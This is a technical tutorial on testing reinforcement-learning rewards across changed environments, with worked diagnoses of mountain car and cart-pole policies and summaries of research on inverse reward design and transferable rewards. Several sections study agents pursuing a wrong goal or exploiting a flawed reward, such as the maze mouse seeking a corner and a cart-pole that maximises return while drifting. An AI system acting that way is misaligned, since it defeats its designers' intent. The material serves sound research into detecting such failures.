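Changing the integrator is normally a good test of whether a policy depends on details of the simulation, and it badly affected some of the pendulum controllers described earlier. In a chaotic system, however, even a harmless change in rounding can alter the return from an individual start, so the tester should compare averages over many starts and suspect the simulator only if they differ by more than the sampling error.

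## Varying gravity, mass and other environment parameters

A policy that succeeds from every start state may still fail when gravity, a mass or the position of the goal changes. Researchers often call these environment parameters the context. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2022) presents a software library for adjusting them in standard tasks. It notes that the context can affect the physics, the reward or both. Moving a goal, for example, changes which actions earn reward but not how the agent moves.

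### Comparing a frozen policy with a retrained one

At each parameter value, the tester runs the original policy without further training (the frozen policy) and trains a new policy with the same reward formula, then plots return and success for both.

| Frozen policy | Retrained policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The frozen policy failed to generalise |
| Fails or succeeds | Earns a high return but fails | The reward is wrong in that environment |
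| Fails with a low return | Fails with a low return | The task is infeasible, the setup is faulty, or the new policy also learned badly |

As with start states, "high" and "low" are relative to an efficient successful policy. Here that policy has to come from the same environment, because the optimal value changes with the physics. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to test the frozen policy across the whole range and retrain at a few parameter values, including one or two where the frozen policy still succeeds.

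A frozen policy may also fail because it can't observe the parameter. Benjamins and colleagues confirm that optimal behaviour requires information about the context. As with starts that look alike to the agent, the test is to add the missing variable to the observations and retrain, here on the whole range of parameter values.

Raising gravity can make the Gymnasium pendulum task infeasible, because the simulator caps the rod's angular speed at 8 radians per second. At the default gravity of 10, the rod needs a speed of about 7.7 at the bottom to coast to the top, so the cap does little harm. At a gravity of 20, it needs about 11. Even if it passes the bottom at 8 and the agent applies full torque all the way up, it stops about 60° short of upright. Both policies therefore fail from the hanging position, and the tester has to raise the cap because no change to the reward can help.

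### Moving the goal in the corridor

In the corridor with the overpaid marker, the agent gets 2 points every time it enters cell 3 and 10 points for reaching the goal in cell 10. Suppose the designer moves the goal and changes nothing else. From start cell 7, with γ = 0.9, the two options are worth:

| Goal cell | Walking to the goal | Looping at the marker | Optimal policy reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
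| 8 | 10.00 | 7.67 | Yes |
| 9 | 9.00 | 7.67 | Yes |
| 10 | 8.10 | 7.67 | Yes |
| 11 | 7.29 | 7.67 | No |
| 12 | 6.56 | 7.67 | No |

Moving the goal one cell, from 10 to 11, makes the optimal policy fail instead of succeed, even though the text of the reward is the same.

The frozen policy learned to walk right from cell 7. If it also walks right from cell 10, where it never had to act during training, it reaches the new goal with a return of 7.29. A well-trained new policy earns a higher return, 7.67, by looping instead of reaching the goal. In that case, a tester who ran only the frozen policy would wrongly conclude that the reward still works.

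The retrained policy's return falls by 10% for each cell that the goal moves away, but from cell 11 onwards it stays at 7.67. A return that no longer depends on the distance to the goal suggests that the agent has stopped going there.

A reward can also pass every test in the original corridor and fail in the new one. With a marker reward of 1.05, the optimal policy reaches a goal in cell 10 from every start. When the goal is in cell 11, walking there from cell 4 is worth 5.31 and looping is worth 5.53, so the agent loops when it starts in any of cells 0 to 4. Moving the goal lowers the largest safe marker reward from 1.12 to 1.01.

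### Controllers trained on a simplified model

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, compared controllers for a real pendulum on a cart. They varied the whole physics model instead of a single parameter. Their laboratory model includes friction and motor inertia. Their simplified model omits both and is linear, so it is accurate only near the upright position. They trained one neural network on each model with the same reward, which gives 1 point for each step in which the cart is within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole is within 0.2 radians of upright.

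They then estimated each controller's region of attraction, the set of starts from which it brings the system to the target and keeps it there. Their success test was stricter than the reward. In a 40-second simulation, the pole had to be within 0.05 radians of upright in the final second, and the cart could never be more than 0.2 metres from the centre. The results for 80,979 starts were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Starts stabilised | Share |
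|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | Simplified model | 26,583 | 33% |
| Simplified model | Laboratory model | 16,318 | 20% |
| Laboratory model | Laboratory model | 46,178 | 57% |

On the laboratory model, the controller trained there stabilised 2.8 times as many starts as the one trained on the simplified model. Both had the same reward, so this is mainly a failure to generalise. But the change of model doesn't explain the whole gap. On the laboratory model, the simplified-model controller stabilised 10,265 fewer starts than it did on the simplified model, but 29,860 fewer than the controller trained on the laboratory model. The simplified model may be harder to control because it has no friction, or the controller trained on it may have learned less well. It is hard to tell with only one controller per model.

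The percentages also depend on how Xu and Tran chose the initial conditions. They began with 5,000 from a large region and then sampled around the ones that had led to success, so 57% isn't the share of the whole region that the controller can handle.

The controller trained on the simplified model also did worse on the real equipment. It failed in three of five runs, and in the other two it kept the pole up but shook constantly. The other controller balanced the pole quickly and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14°. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from anticlockwise ones, which suggests imperfect learning unless the equipment is lopsided.

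Xu and Tran also calculated how strongly each of the model's 12 parameters affected the motion. Friction on the cart, which the simplified model omits, ranked fifth under the controller trained without it and ninth under the other. They consider this friction one of the main likely causes of the failures in the laboratory. This kind of ranking can help a tester decide which parameters to vary first, but it has to be calculated with the controller running, because the controller changes the order.

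### A competent policy that pursues the wrong goal

A frozen policy can fail in a way that looks as if a wrong reward caused it. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy remains competent in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to that corner and ignore the cheese.

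Suppose the best return in every maze is 1, and the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, so the training signal to correct it is weak. If the cheese is outside the corner in 99% of the mazes after training, the mouse's average could fall to 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the environments that reveal a wrong goal are rare enough in training, a policy with that goal can be as close to optimal as training requires.

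The shortfall again distinguishes this case from a wrong reward. It is large for the mouse that runs past the cheese and zero for the looping agent in the corridor.

Changing a parameter at random often doesn't reveal which goal a policy has learned. For example, a policy that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner will behave the same way in a bigger maze if the cheese is still in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call an environment "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly on the right one. They propose training the policy against an adversary that picks the environments where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. They prove that a policy whose worst-case shortfall is within ε of the smallest achievable is also within ε of the best return, however the mix of environments changes. They assume in the proof that the policy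 can observe which environment it is in.

In the grid-world experiments, training methods based on this idea were more robust than sampling environments at random, but they still sometimes produced policies with the wrong goal. The approach also relies on the reward being correct in unusual environments. In the corridor with its goal in cell 11, an adversary that selected for large shortfalls would push the agent towards the loop.

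### One benchmark as a family of tasks

Conclusions about learning methods can also change with the environment parameters. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang et al., 2022) treats benchmarks as families of related tasks and trains a separate policy for each task. All of its experiments therefore evaluate retrained policies.

Jayawardana and colleagues' main example is traffic signals at 164 intersections in Salt Lake City. They measured the average delay per vehicle relative to a simple controller with fixed timings, so a score below 1 is an improvement, and weighted the intersections by how common each type is. IPPO, one of four reinforcement-learning methods in the study, scored 0.84 on the single intersection used for earlier results but 1.7 across the full set, the worst of all six methods. A tuned fixed-time controller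 and another method without learning beat all four learning methods. These results show that a good score at one intersection is weak evidence of good performance at the others, but Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for traffic signals.

They also built a family of 576 cart-poles. All four methods they tested scored perfectly on the standard cart-pole. PPO and TRPO did best across the family, solving 61% and 56% of the variants optimally, and all four methods struggled with about 17% of them.

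Some of those variants are impossible to solve. The paper's appendix lists pushing forces of 1, 50 and 100, compared with 10 in the standard task. With a force of 100, the lightest cart and the shortest pole, a single push gives the pole an angular speed of nearly 300 radians per second, and it passes the 12° limit on the next step. The agent has to push left or right, so no policy can prevent this. Under Gymnasium's equations, at least 51 of the 576 variants end on the second step for this reason. They would account for about half of the variants on which every method failed, so a feasibility check should come before any conclusion about the methods or the reward.

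In a smaller experiment, PPO never learned to swing the rod up on one of five pendulums, which raises the question of whether the reward suits the whole family. Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that designers may fit a reward's weights to one version of a task, leaving the torque penalty too strong for heavier rods.

A rough calculation for the heaviest rod, with a mass of 3 and a length of 10, makes this plausible. Holding it horizontal takes a torque of 150, which loses 22.5 points per step at the default weight, while hanging motionless loses only 9.87. Over a whole episode, a smooth four-second lift loses about 1,300 points and hanging loses 1,974, so lifting is better. But with γ = 0.99, the lift loses about 990 points and hanging about 850, so hanging is better. This shows that a penalty too small to matter for the standard rod can determine whether lifting a heavier one is worthwhile.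 It doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because there may be a way to lift the rod with a smaller penalty.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If a reward can be right in one environment and wrong in the next, an agent shouldn't follow it literally everywhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

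P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces)

A larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true reward:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × true return of that behaviour) / Z

Z is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. It depends on the candidate true reward, and without it the rule would favour candidates that give high returns to everything.

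The corridor shows how the update works. Suppose the designer tested the agent only from cell 7, with the goal in cell 10, and considered marker rewards of 2 and 3. A reward of 2 makes the agent walk to the goal, while 3 makes it loop, so the designer chose 2. The agent considers two explanations for this choice. Each visit to the marker may be worth 2 points, or visits may be worth nothing and the designer added the 2 points only to help the agent.

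If the visits are worth 2, walking has a true return of 8.10 and looping 7.67. With β = 10, the designer would choose the reward that leads to walking with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4.26)) = 0.986. If the visits are worth nothing, that probability is practically 1. If the agent starts from even odds, its belief that the visits are worth nothing rises only to 1/(1 + 0.986), or 50.3%. The agent learns almost nothing about the marker from the designer's choice because it never visits the marker in the tested case.

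Now the goal moves to cell 11. Walking there is worth 7.29 under both explanations, while looping is worth 7.67 under one and 0 under the other. An agent that follows the written reward loops, while one that plans for the worst case walks to the goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of cautious planning. Their agent samples possible true rewards from its belief and chooses the path with the best worst-case return. They do not maximise the expected reward because that would be the same as planning with one average reward, which ignores the uncertainty.

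"Inverse Reward Design" compared a cautious robot with one that took its reward function literally. Both were tested in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test map lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The cautious robot entered lava less often in both versions.

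In harder versions, the robot received only 50 numerical measurements of each cell. The designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted a reward directly to the measurements, the results were similar to those in the simple versions. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

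Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. The method also requires the agent to consider the true reward, or something close to it, as a possibility. Finally, it assumes that the designer's testing was sound. If the designer had tested the corridor with the goal in cell 11 and kept a reward that made the agent loop, the same update would leave the agent practically certain that the designer intended it to loop.

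### Choosing the next environment to test

An agent can ask the designer about the doubtful cases instead of acting cautiously. In He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes a new environment, the designer writes or revises a reward for it, and the system updates its belief as before. The designer can write a separate reward for the new environment or one reward that works in all the environments so far. With a single reward, the exponent adds up the true returns across those environments.

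The system chooses the environment with the largest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer's answer

It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when two explanations are equally likely. In the corridor example, asking again about the goal in cell 10 has an expected information gain of about 0.007 bits, because the designer would want the same behaviour under both explanations. Asking about the goal in cell 11 has an expected gain of 0.93 bits, because a designer who cares about marker visits would prefer the loop there and one who doesn't would prefer the walk.

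He and Dragan tested the method on a simple driving task in which a car merges into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. They varied the starting positions of these obstacles, which gave about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for the final test. To choose each environment, the system compared 64 random candidates using 500 sampled rewards. This required solving up to 32,000 planning problems, which took about four minutes in batches.

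With simulated designers, the method produced better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the closest obstacles. The crowded scenes were often repetitive, and earlier versions of the reward had usually dealt with them already. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road. However, the simulated designers followed the same type of formula that the system used to interpret them, which probably helped the method.

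The study with real people is therefore more informative. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards over four rounds with each method. He and Dragan judged the resulting driving with seven tests that were not part of the reward, including tests for collisions, leaving the road and driving too fast. Rewards designed with the information-gain method led to the fewest violations on average.

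They also considered the simpler method of choosing environments by the number of violations. But some of the environments that experts rated as the worst failures involved no violations, and in several of these the car narrowly avoided a collision. A tester who searches only for failures on a fixed success measure would miss these cases, so showing a person some high-information cases is worthwhile even when every automatic test passes.

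### Reusing a learned reward in changed environments

A reward learned from human feedback, as in many systems, can also stop working when the physics changes. Skalse and Abate show that a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to produce the right optimal policy under another, even a very similar one. One reason is that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour under the original physics. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of +10 and −10 for these outcomes have the same effect on behaviour as rewards of 0 and 0. If a change in the physics makes the first outcome 80% likely, the action is worth an average of 6 points under the first pair of rewards and still 0 under the second.

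Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, tested how well learned rewards work under such changes. Their method learns one reward from up to four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two episodes, ratings, and signals to stop. After learning the reward in the normal environment, they held it fixed, changed the physics and trained new policies on it. They scored each policy by the true reward, on a scale where random actions score 0 and a policy trained on the true reward in the normal environment scores 100. For comparison, they also tested a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations, without retraining it after the physics changed.

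The tests replaced up to 80% of the agent's actions with random ones in grid worlds, changed the relative lengths of the two links in Acrobot, and increased gravity from 10 to 12 and added wind in a lunar-lander game. Rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback combined generally held up better than those learned from one kind, and better than imitation. The lander was a partial exception, because rewards learned from demonstrations alone also held up well there. In the normal lander environment, they scored 115.7, compared with 93.5 for the combined feedback. Imitation did much worse as gravity and wind increased, as one might expect of a frozen policy.

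A score can fall in these tests even if the learned reward is no worse. In the grid worlds, every method fell to 0 when the noise reached 80%. The agent has five actions, and at that noise level each is equally likely whatever the policy chooses, so even a policy trained on the true reward would score 0. The reference score of 100 also comes from the unchanged environment. It would be fairer to compare each policy with one trained on the true reward under the same changed physics.

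*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a learned reward as transferable if its optimal policy is within a margin ε of optimal for the true reward in every environment of interest. The paper studies rewards learned from several experts who share one true reward but act under different physics.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the environments for demonstrations. Their method first cycles through all available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then collects demonstrations where they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour. They measure the result by the worst shortfall under the true reward across the environments. In their experiments, the method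 needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Their guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so they don't hold if the designer has left out a feature that matters.

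## Two full diagnoses: mountain car and cart-pole

This section applies the whole procedure to mountain car and cart-pole, two of the Gymnasium tasks introduced at the start. The mountain car policy fails even though its reward is sound. The cart-pole policy earns the maximum return without doing what its designer wanted. Both policies are invented, and their numbers come from calculations, not training runs. The constants come from the Farama Foundation's documentation, except for cart-pole's time step, which the documentation doesn't give. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction* (2019) gives it as 0.02 seconds.

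### A car that never leaves the valley

Suppose a trained policy for continuous mountain car hardly uses the engine. The tester runs it from 21 starting positions, spaced 0.01 apart from −0.6 to −0.4. One episode per position is enough because the policy and the simulator are both deterministic. Every return is close to 0, and the car never reaches the goal, so every episode runs to the 999-step limit.

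The next step is to find out what a competent policy could earn. One simple rule is to push at full power in the direction the car is moving, and to push left when it is at rest. From −0.5, the car rolls left to about −1.04, stops after roughly 44 steps, and reaches the goal 34 steps later. From any default start, it reaches the goal in 75 to 85 steps. If the car starts near −0.4, it hits the left wall, where the simulator sets its velocity to zero, but the slope there is steep enough to get it moving again.

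At 0.1 points per step, the rule's return is about 92 from every start, so the policy falls short by at least 91 points everywhere. The symptom is the policy's low return rather than its flat profile, since the rule's profile is nearly flat too.

Failure with a large shortfall usually means poor learning, and the reward isn't the cause here either. Without a discount, reaching the goal earns more than standing still, even if the car uses full power for all 999 steps.

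The rule also excludes several other explanations. The task is feasible, and the time limit is more than ten times as long as necessary. Missing information isn't the cause, because the rule uses only the car's velocity, which the agent observes. The tester can also run the rule through the logging code used for the policy. If the log shows about −8 instead of 92, the 100 points for reaching the goal aren't being recorded.

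This failure is well known. *MountainCarContinuous v0*, a page from the task's original documentation, warns that an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough "will figure out that it is better not to move". The agent then stops exploring, so it never discovers the reward for reaching the goal.

### Where the discount changes the answer

The agent may have learned with a discount, so the tester should repeat the comparison with one. If a car at full power reaches the goal on step N, its discounted return is

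100γᴺ⁻¹ − 0.1 × (1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹)

With γ = 0.99, the sum in brackets is 100 × (1 − γᴺ), so the return becomes

100γᴺ⁻¹ − 10 × (1 − γᴺ)

This is zero when 109.9 × γᴺ⁻¹ = 10, which gives N − 1 = ln(10.99)/0.01005 = 238.5. Reaching the goal at full power is therefore better than standing still if it takes 239 steps or fewer, and worse if it takes longer.

| Steps to the goal at full power | Undiscounted return | Return with γ = 0.99 |
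|---|---|---|
| 78 | 92.2 | 40.7 |
| 150 | 85.0 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 80.0 | 4.9 |
| 239 | 76.1 | 0.05 |
| 284 | 71.6 | −3.6 |
| 999 | 0.1 | −10.0 |

From the default starts, the simple rule reaches the goal well within the 239-step limit, so the reward is still sound at this discount. But the discount can make learning harder. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) tested an agent designed to explore, which first reached the goal after a median of 284 steps. That agent didn't learn from Gymnasium's reward, but the figure is a rough guide to how long a first success can take. A learner whose first success took 284 steps at full power would get a discounted return of −3.6, which is worse than standing still, even though a practised agent could get about 40.

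*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure at this discount. With the ordinary reward, only one in ten agents reached the goal, and the rest stayed at the bottom of the valley. Both this paper and *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) give the effort penalty as the square of the action, which is ten times the documented penalty, so the constant in the installed code is worth checking.

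With the larger penalty, the full-power rule has a discounted return of about −8 starting from −0.5, which is worse than standing still. But standing still is not optimal under this reward. At three-quarters power, the penalty per step is 44% smaller and the trip still takes only about 85 steps, so the return is about +11. The failure of the other nine agents was therefore also a learning failure. The break-even point of 239 steps applies only to full power. A gentler policy has a smaller penalty per step, so it can take somewhat longer and still do better than standing still.

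### A weaker engine and a worse start

Now suppose the engine has only 20% of its normal power. Starting from −0.5, the car has to rock back and forth several times and needs about 330 steps at full throttle to reach the goal. Its undiscounted return is 67, so reaching the goal is still much better than standing still. With γ = 0.99, its return is about −6. Using less throttle reduces the loss but, by a rough estimate, not by enough to make the goal worthwhile. Standing still is therefore the best policy under the discounted objective, so a well-trained agent would stand still and show no shortfall.

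With this engine, a car starting from rest at the left wall (−1.2) can roll down and reach the goal in about 57 steps, for a discounted return of about 53. The same reward and discount therefore lead to the right behaviour from −1.2 and the wrong behaviour from −0.5. With less than about 18% of normal power, the car can't reach the goal even from the wall, so failure at that power gives no information about the reward.

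The smallest repair for the 20% engine is to raise the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the break-even point at full power moves from 239 steps to 693, and the 330-step trip earns about 44. If the diagnosis is right, an agent retrained with only this change should reach the goal from −0.5. If it doesn't, it may have failed to find the goal while exploring, as in the original case, so both versions should start with the same exploration help.

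### Repairing the exploration

With the standard engine, the reward and discount don't need to change, but the agent needs to reach the goal at least once early in training. One way to achieve this is to hold each random action for several steps instead of choosing a new one at every step. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, a policy that pushed at full power in random directions, holding each push for ten steps, reached the goal in 72% of episodes.

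Another way is to add one successful episode, which the simple rule can provide, to the training data. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, tried this on a swing-up task with a real cart-pole. In one version, the cost was the same nearly everywhere until the pole was almost upright, so the agent had little to guide it. The agent learned the task in four of five training runs, finding its best policy after 76 to 234 episodes, but in the fifth it never found the goal in 300 episodes. With one demonstration added, it succeeded in both runs tried, after 72 and 107 episodes. Two runs are too few to measure the improvement, but they show that the agent could learn the task without any change to the cost function.

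A badly chosen bonus may not help. Xiao and colleagues tried potential-based shaping with a potential that rose as the car moved right. Two of ten agents reached the goal, compared with one without shaping. This potential penalises moving left, which the car has to do to build up speed. They then used a bonus that also depended on the action and favoured pushing in the direction of travel, and the best version got all ten agents to the goal. Over a whole episode, these bonuses cancel except for the last one, which is worth at most 1 point, so they hardly change how the policies rank.

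Replacing the effort penalty with −1 per step, as in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, is a bigger change. A car that stands still then loses 999 points over a full episode, and a faster trip always scores higher. But the reward no longer penalizes effort, which is wrong if the designer wants to save fuel. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous* reports time and fuel as two separate rewards, and logging both this way would show whether a repair had improved one but worsened the other. Rewriting the reward may also make little difference. In Adalat and Belardinelli's mountain-car experiments, average task completion during training was 40% with the default reward and 37% and 42% with their two alternatives.

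To confirm the diagnosis, the tester could train ten agents with the demonstration and ten without it, keeping the reward, discount, start range and amount of training the same. If exploration was the problem, most agents trained with the demonstration should reach the goal from all 21 starts, with undiscounted returns of about 90 or more. If those agents still don't move, the next thing to check is the learning code.

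### A balanced pole on a drifting cart

The second policy keeps the pole upright in cart-pole, but the cart drifts right at a steady 0.2 metres per second. The policy scores 500 every time from the default starts, above the 475 that counts as good performance. The designer wanted the cart to stay near the centre of the track.

Recording the cart's position gives the first evidence. The cart moves 0.004 metres to the right per step, so 500 steps after starting at the centre it is 2 metres away, 0.4 metres from the edge. The policy has the highest possible return, but its success rate is zero if success means staying within 0.5 metres of the centre for the last 100 steps.

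Whether a test detects this drift depends on its success measure. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) counts an episode as faulty if the cart leaves the track, whatever its return. By this measure, 733 of 2,111 sampled episodes were faulty, though 611 of the sampled episodes came from training and the finished agent was weak. The measure is useful for finding crashes, but it would miss the drift from the default starts because the episode ends before the cart reaches the edge.

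The next step is to vary the starting position. Gymnasium's reset option applies one pair of bounds to all four state variables, so widening it to ±1 would also tilt the pole by up to 57°, far beyond the 12° limit. The tester should set the cart's position directly instead. From position x, the number of steps before the cart reaches the edge is

(2.4 − x)/(0.2 × 0.02) = 600 − 250x

The return is the smaller of this number and 500.

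| Starting position (metres) | Steps to the edge | Undiscounted return | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 850 | 500 | 99.3 |
| 0 | 600 | 500 | 99.3 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 500 | 99.3 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 400 | 98.2 |
| 1.0 | 350 | 350 | 97.0 |
| 1.2 | 300 | 300 | 95.1 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 63.4 |

The undiscounted profile is flat up to 0.4 metres and then falls by 250 points per metre. A loss of 250 steps per metre means the cart drifts 0.004 metres per step. The default starts lie within 0.05 metres of the centre. From there the cart takes at least 587 steps to reach the edge, so these starts can't reveal the problem.

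The same narrow range can make other controllers look better than they are. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction* reports that its controller balanced the pole in all trials, and attributes this to the small variation in starting states. Drift like this also occurs in practice. *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Robot Learning and Planning* (2016) includes a learned cart-pole policy that moves slightly to the right while keeping the pole balanced. The runaway cart in the swing-up task was a more extreme case.

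### Why the agent has no reason to stop

The policy already earns the maximum return of 500 from the default starts, so poor learning can't explain the drift. Any steady drift of up to 0.235 metres per second earns the same return from all of these starts. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity, so missing information can't explain the drift either. The track is frictionless, so a cart moving at constant speed under an upright pole needs no push to keep going, and balancing the pole doesn't slow it down.

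The low return from 1 metre is a separate problem. The physics and the reward are symmetrical, so a mirror image of the policy would drift left and score 500 from there, 150 points more than the original policy. Training from wider starts might remove this difference, but it wouldn't necessarily bring the cart back to the centre.

Discounting makes the loss from drifting even smaller. A failure at step 300 loses 40% of the undiscounted return, but with γ = 0.99 the agent still earns 95.1 of a possible 99.3. Removing the time limit would make little difference at this discount, because balancing forever would be worth 100 and drifting off the track at step 600 would be worth 99.8. With γ = 0.999, the same two outcomes would be worth 1,000 and 451.

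The drift is therefore possible because the reward ignores position, the time limit ends the episode before the cart reaches the edge, and the starts are all close to the centre. Changing the setup would fix only part of this. With a limit of 3,000 steps and no discount, drifting from the centre would earn 600 of 3,000 points, so the agent would have a strong reason to stay on the track. But it could still earn all 3,000 by stopping 2 metres from the centre or by rolling back and forth between the two ends.

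### Choosing how much to penalise position

If the designer only needs the cart to stay on the track, the reward can stay the same, and a longer time limit, a higher discount factor and a wider range of starting states should fix the problem. If the cart has to stay near the centre, the reward needs to depend on position.

The PyTorchRL library includes a cart-pole reward equal to the cosine of the pole's angle minus 0.01x². With the pole upright, this reward is only slightly higher at the centre. Over 500 steps, the drifting cart would lose about 6.7 points and score 493, still above the threshold of 475. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it would lose less than 0.3 of a possible 99.3 points. Drifting would no longer be optimal, but the difference might be too small for the agent to learn from.

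A stronger option that is still simple is

reward per step = 1 − (x/2.4)²

From the centre, the drifting policy would score about 384 instead of 500, and with γ = 0.99 it would lose 4.8 points. The reward is never negative while the cart is on the track, so the agent can't gain by ending the episode early. A reward of 1 − x² would be riskier because it is negative more than 1 metre from the centre. An agent that started near the edge might do better by running off the track.

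Lange and colleagues make a similar check on their real cart-pole. Each ordinary step has a cost of 0.01, and hitting the end of the track has a cost of 1. With their discount of 0.98, the ordinary costs can't add up to more than 0.5, so crashing to avoid them is never worthwhile. Steps outside a central region of the track also have the full step cost, even if the pole is upright.

### Confirming that the cart stays centred

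The tester should train several agents with the old reward and several with the new one, keeping everything else the same. Agents trained with the old reward may drift in different directions and at different speeds, or not at all, because all of these behaviours earn 500. Agents trained with the new reward should all stay near the centre. A single new agent that keeps the cart centred would be weak evidence, since the old reward could also have produced one by chance. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) recommends several runs because results varied widely between candidate rewards written by language models and the average candidate failed.

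Both groups need to be compared on the original return, the cart's final position and the success rate. Comparing their training returns would be misleading because the new reward is lower everywhere except at the centre. The test should include starts on both sides of the track and episodes much longer than 500 steps. *Counterfactual Control for Free from Generative Models* (2017) used a reward that kept the cart-pole near its starting position and trained for balance over 3,000 steps. *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* (2020) raised the target to 100,000 steps and tested each final policy from 100 different starts. The drifting policy would fail either test at about step 600 if it began at the centre.

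If the new agents still don't stay near the centre, the tester has to compare their returns with a centred controller's before changing the reward again. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, describe a case where the position reward was right but some agents got stuck. The cart had to visit a region on the left and then stay in one on the right. The agent earned 1 point per step at first, 2 per step after reaching the left region, and 10 per step in the right one. Some agents stayed on the left and earned about 800, although moving to the right region would have earned them about 3,000.

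That is a large shortfall, so the reward wasn't the cause. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues left it unchanged and added a rule that ended the episode if the cart stayed in the left half for 300 consecutive steps after the early part of the episode. All ten agents they trained with the rule eventually earned about 3,000.
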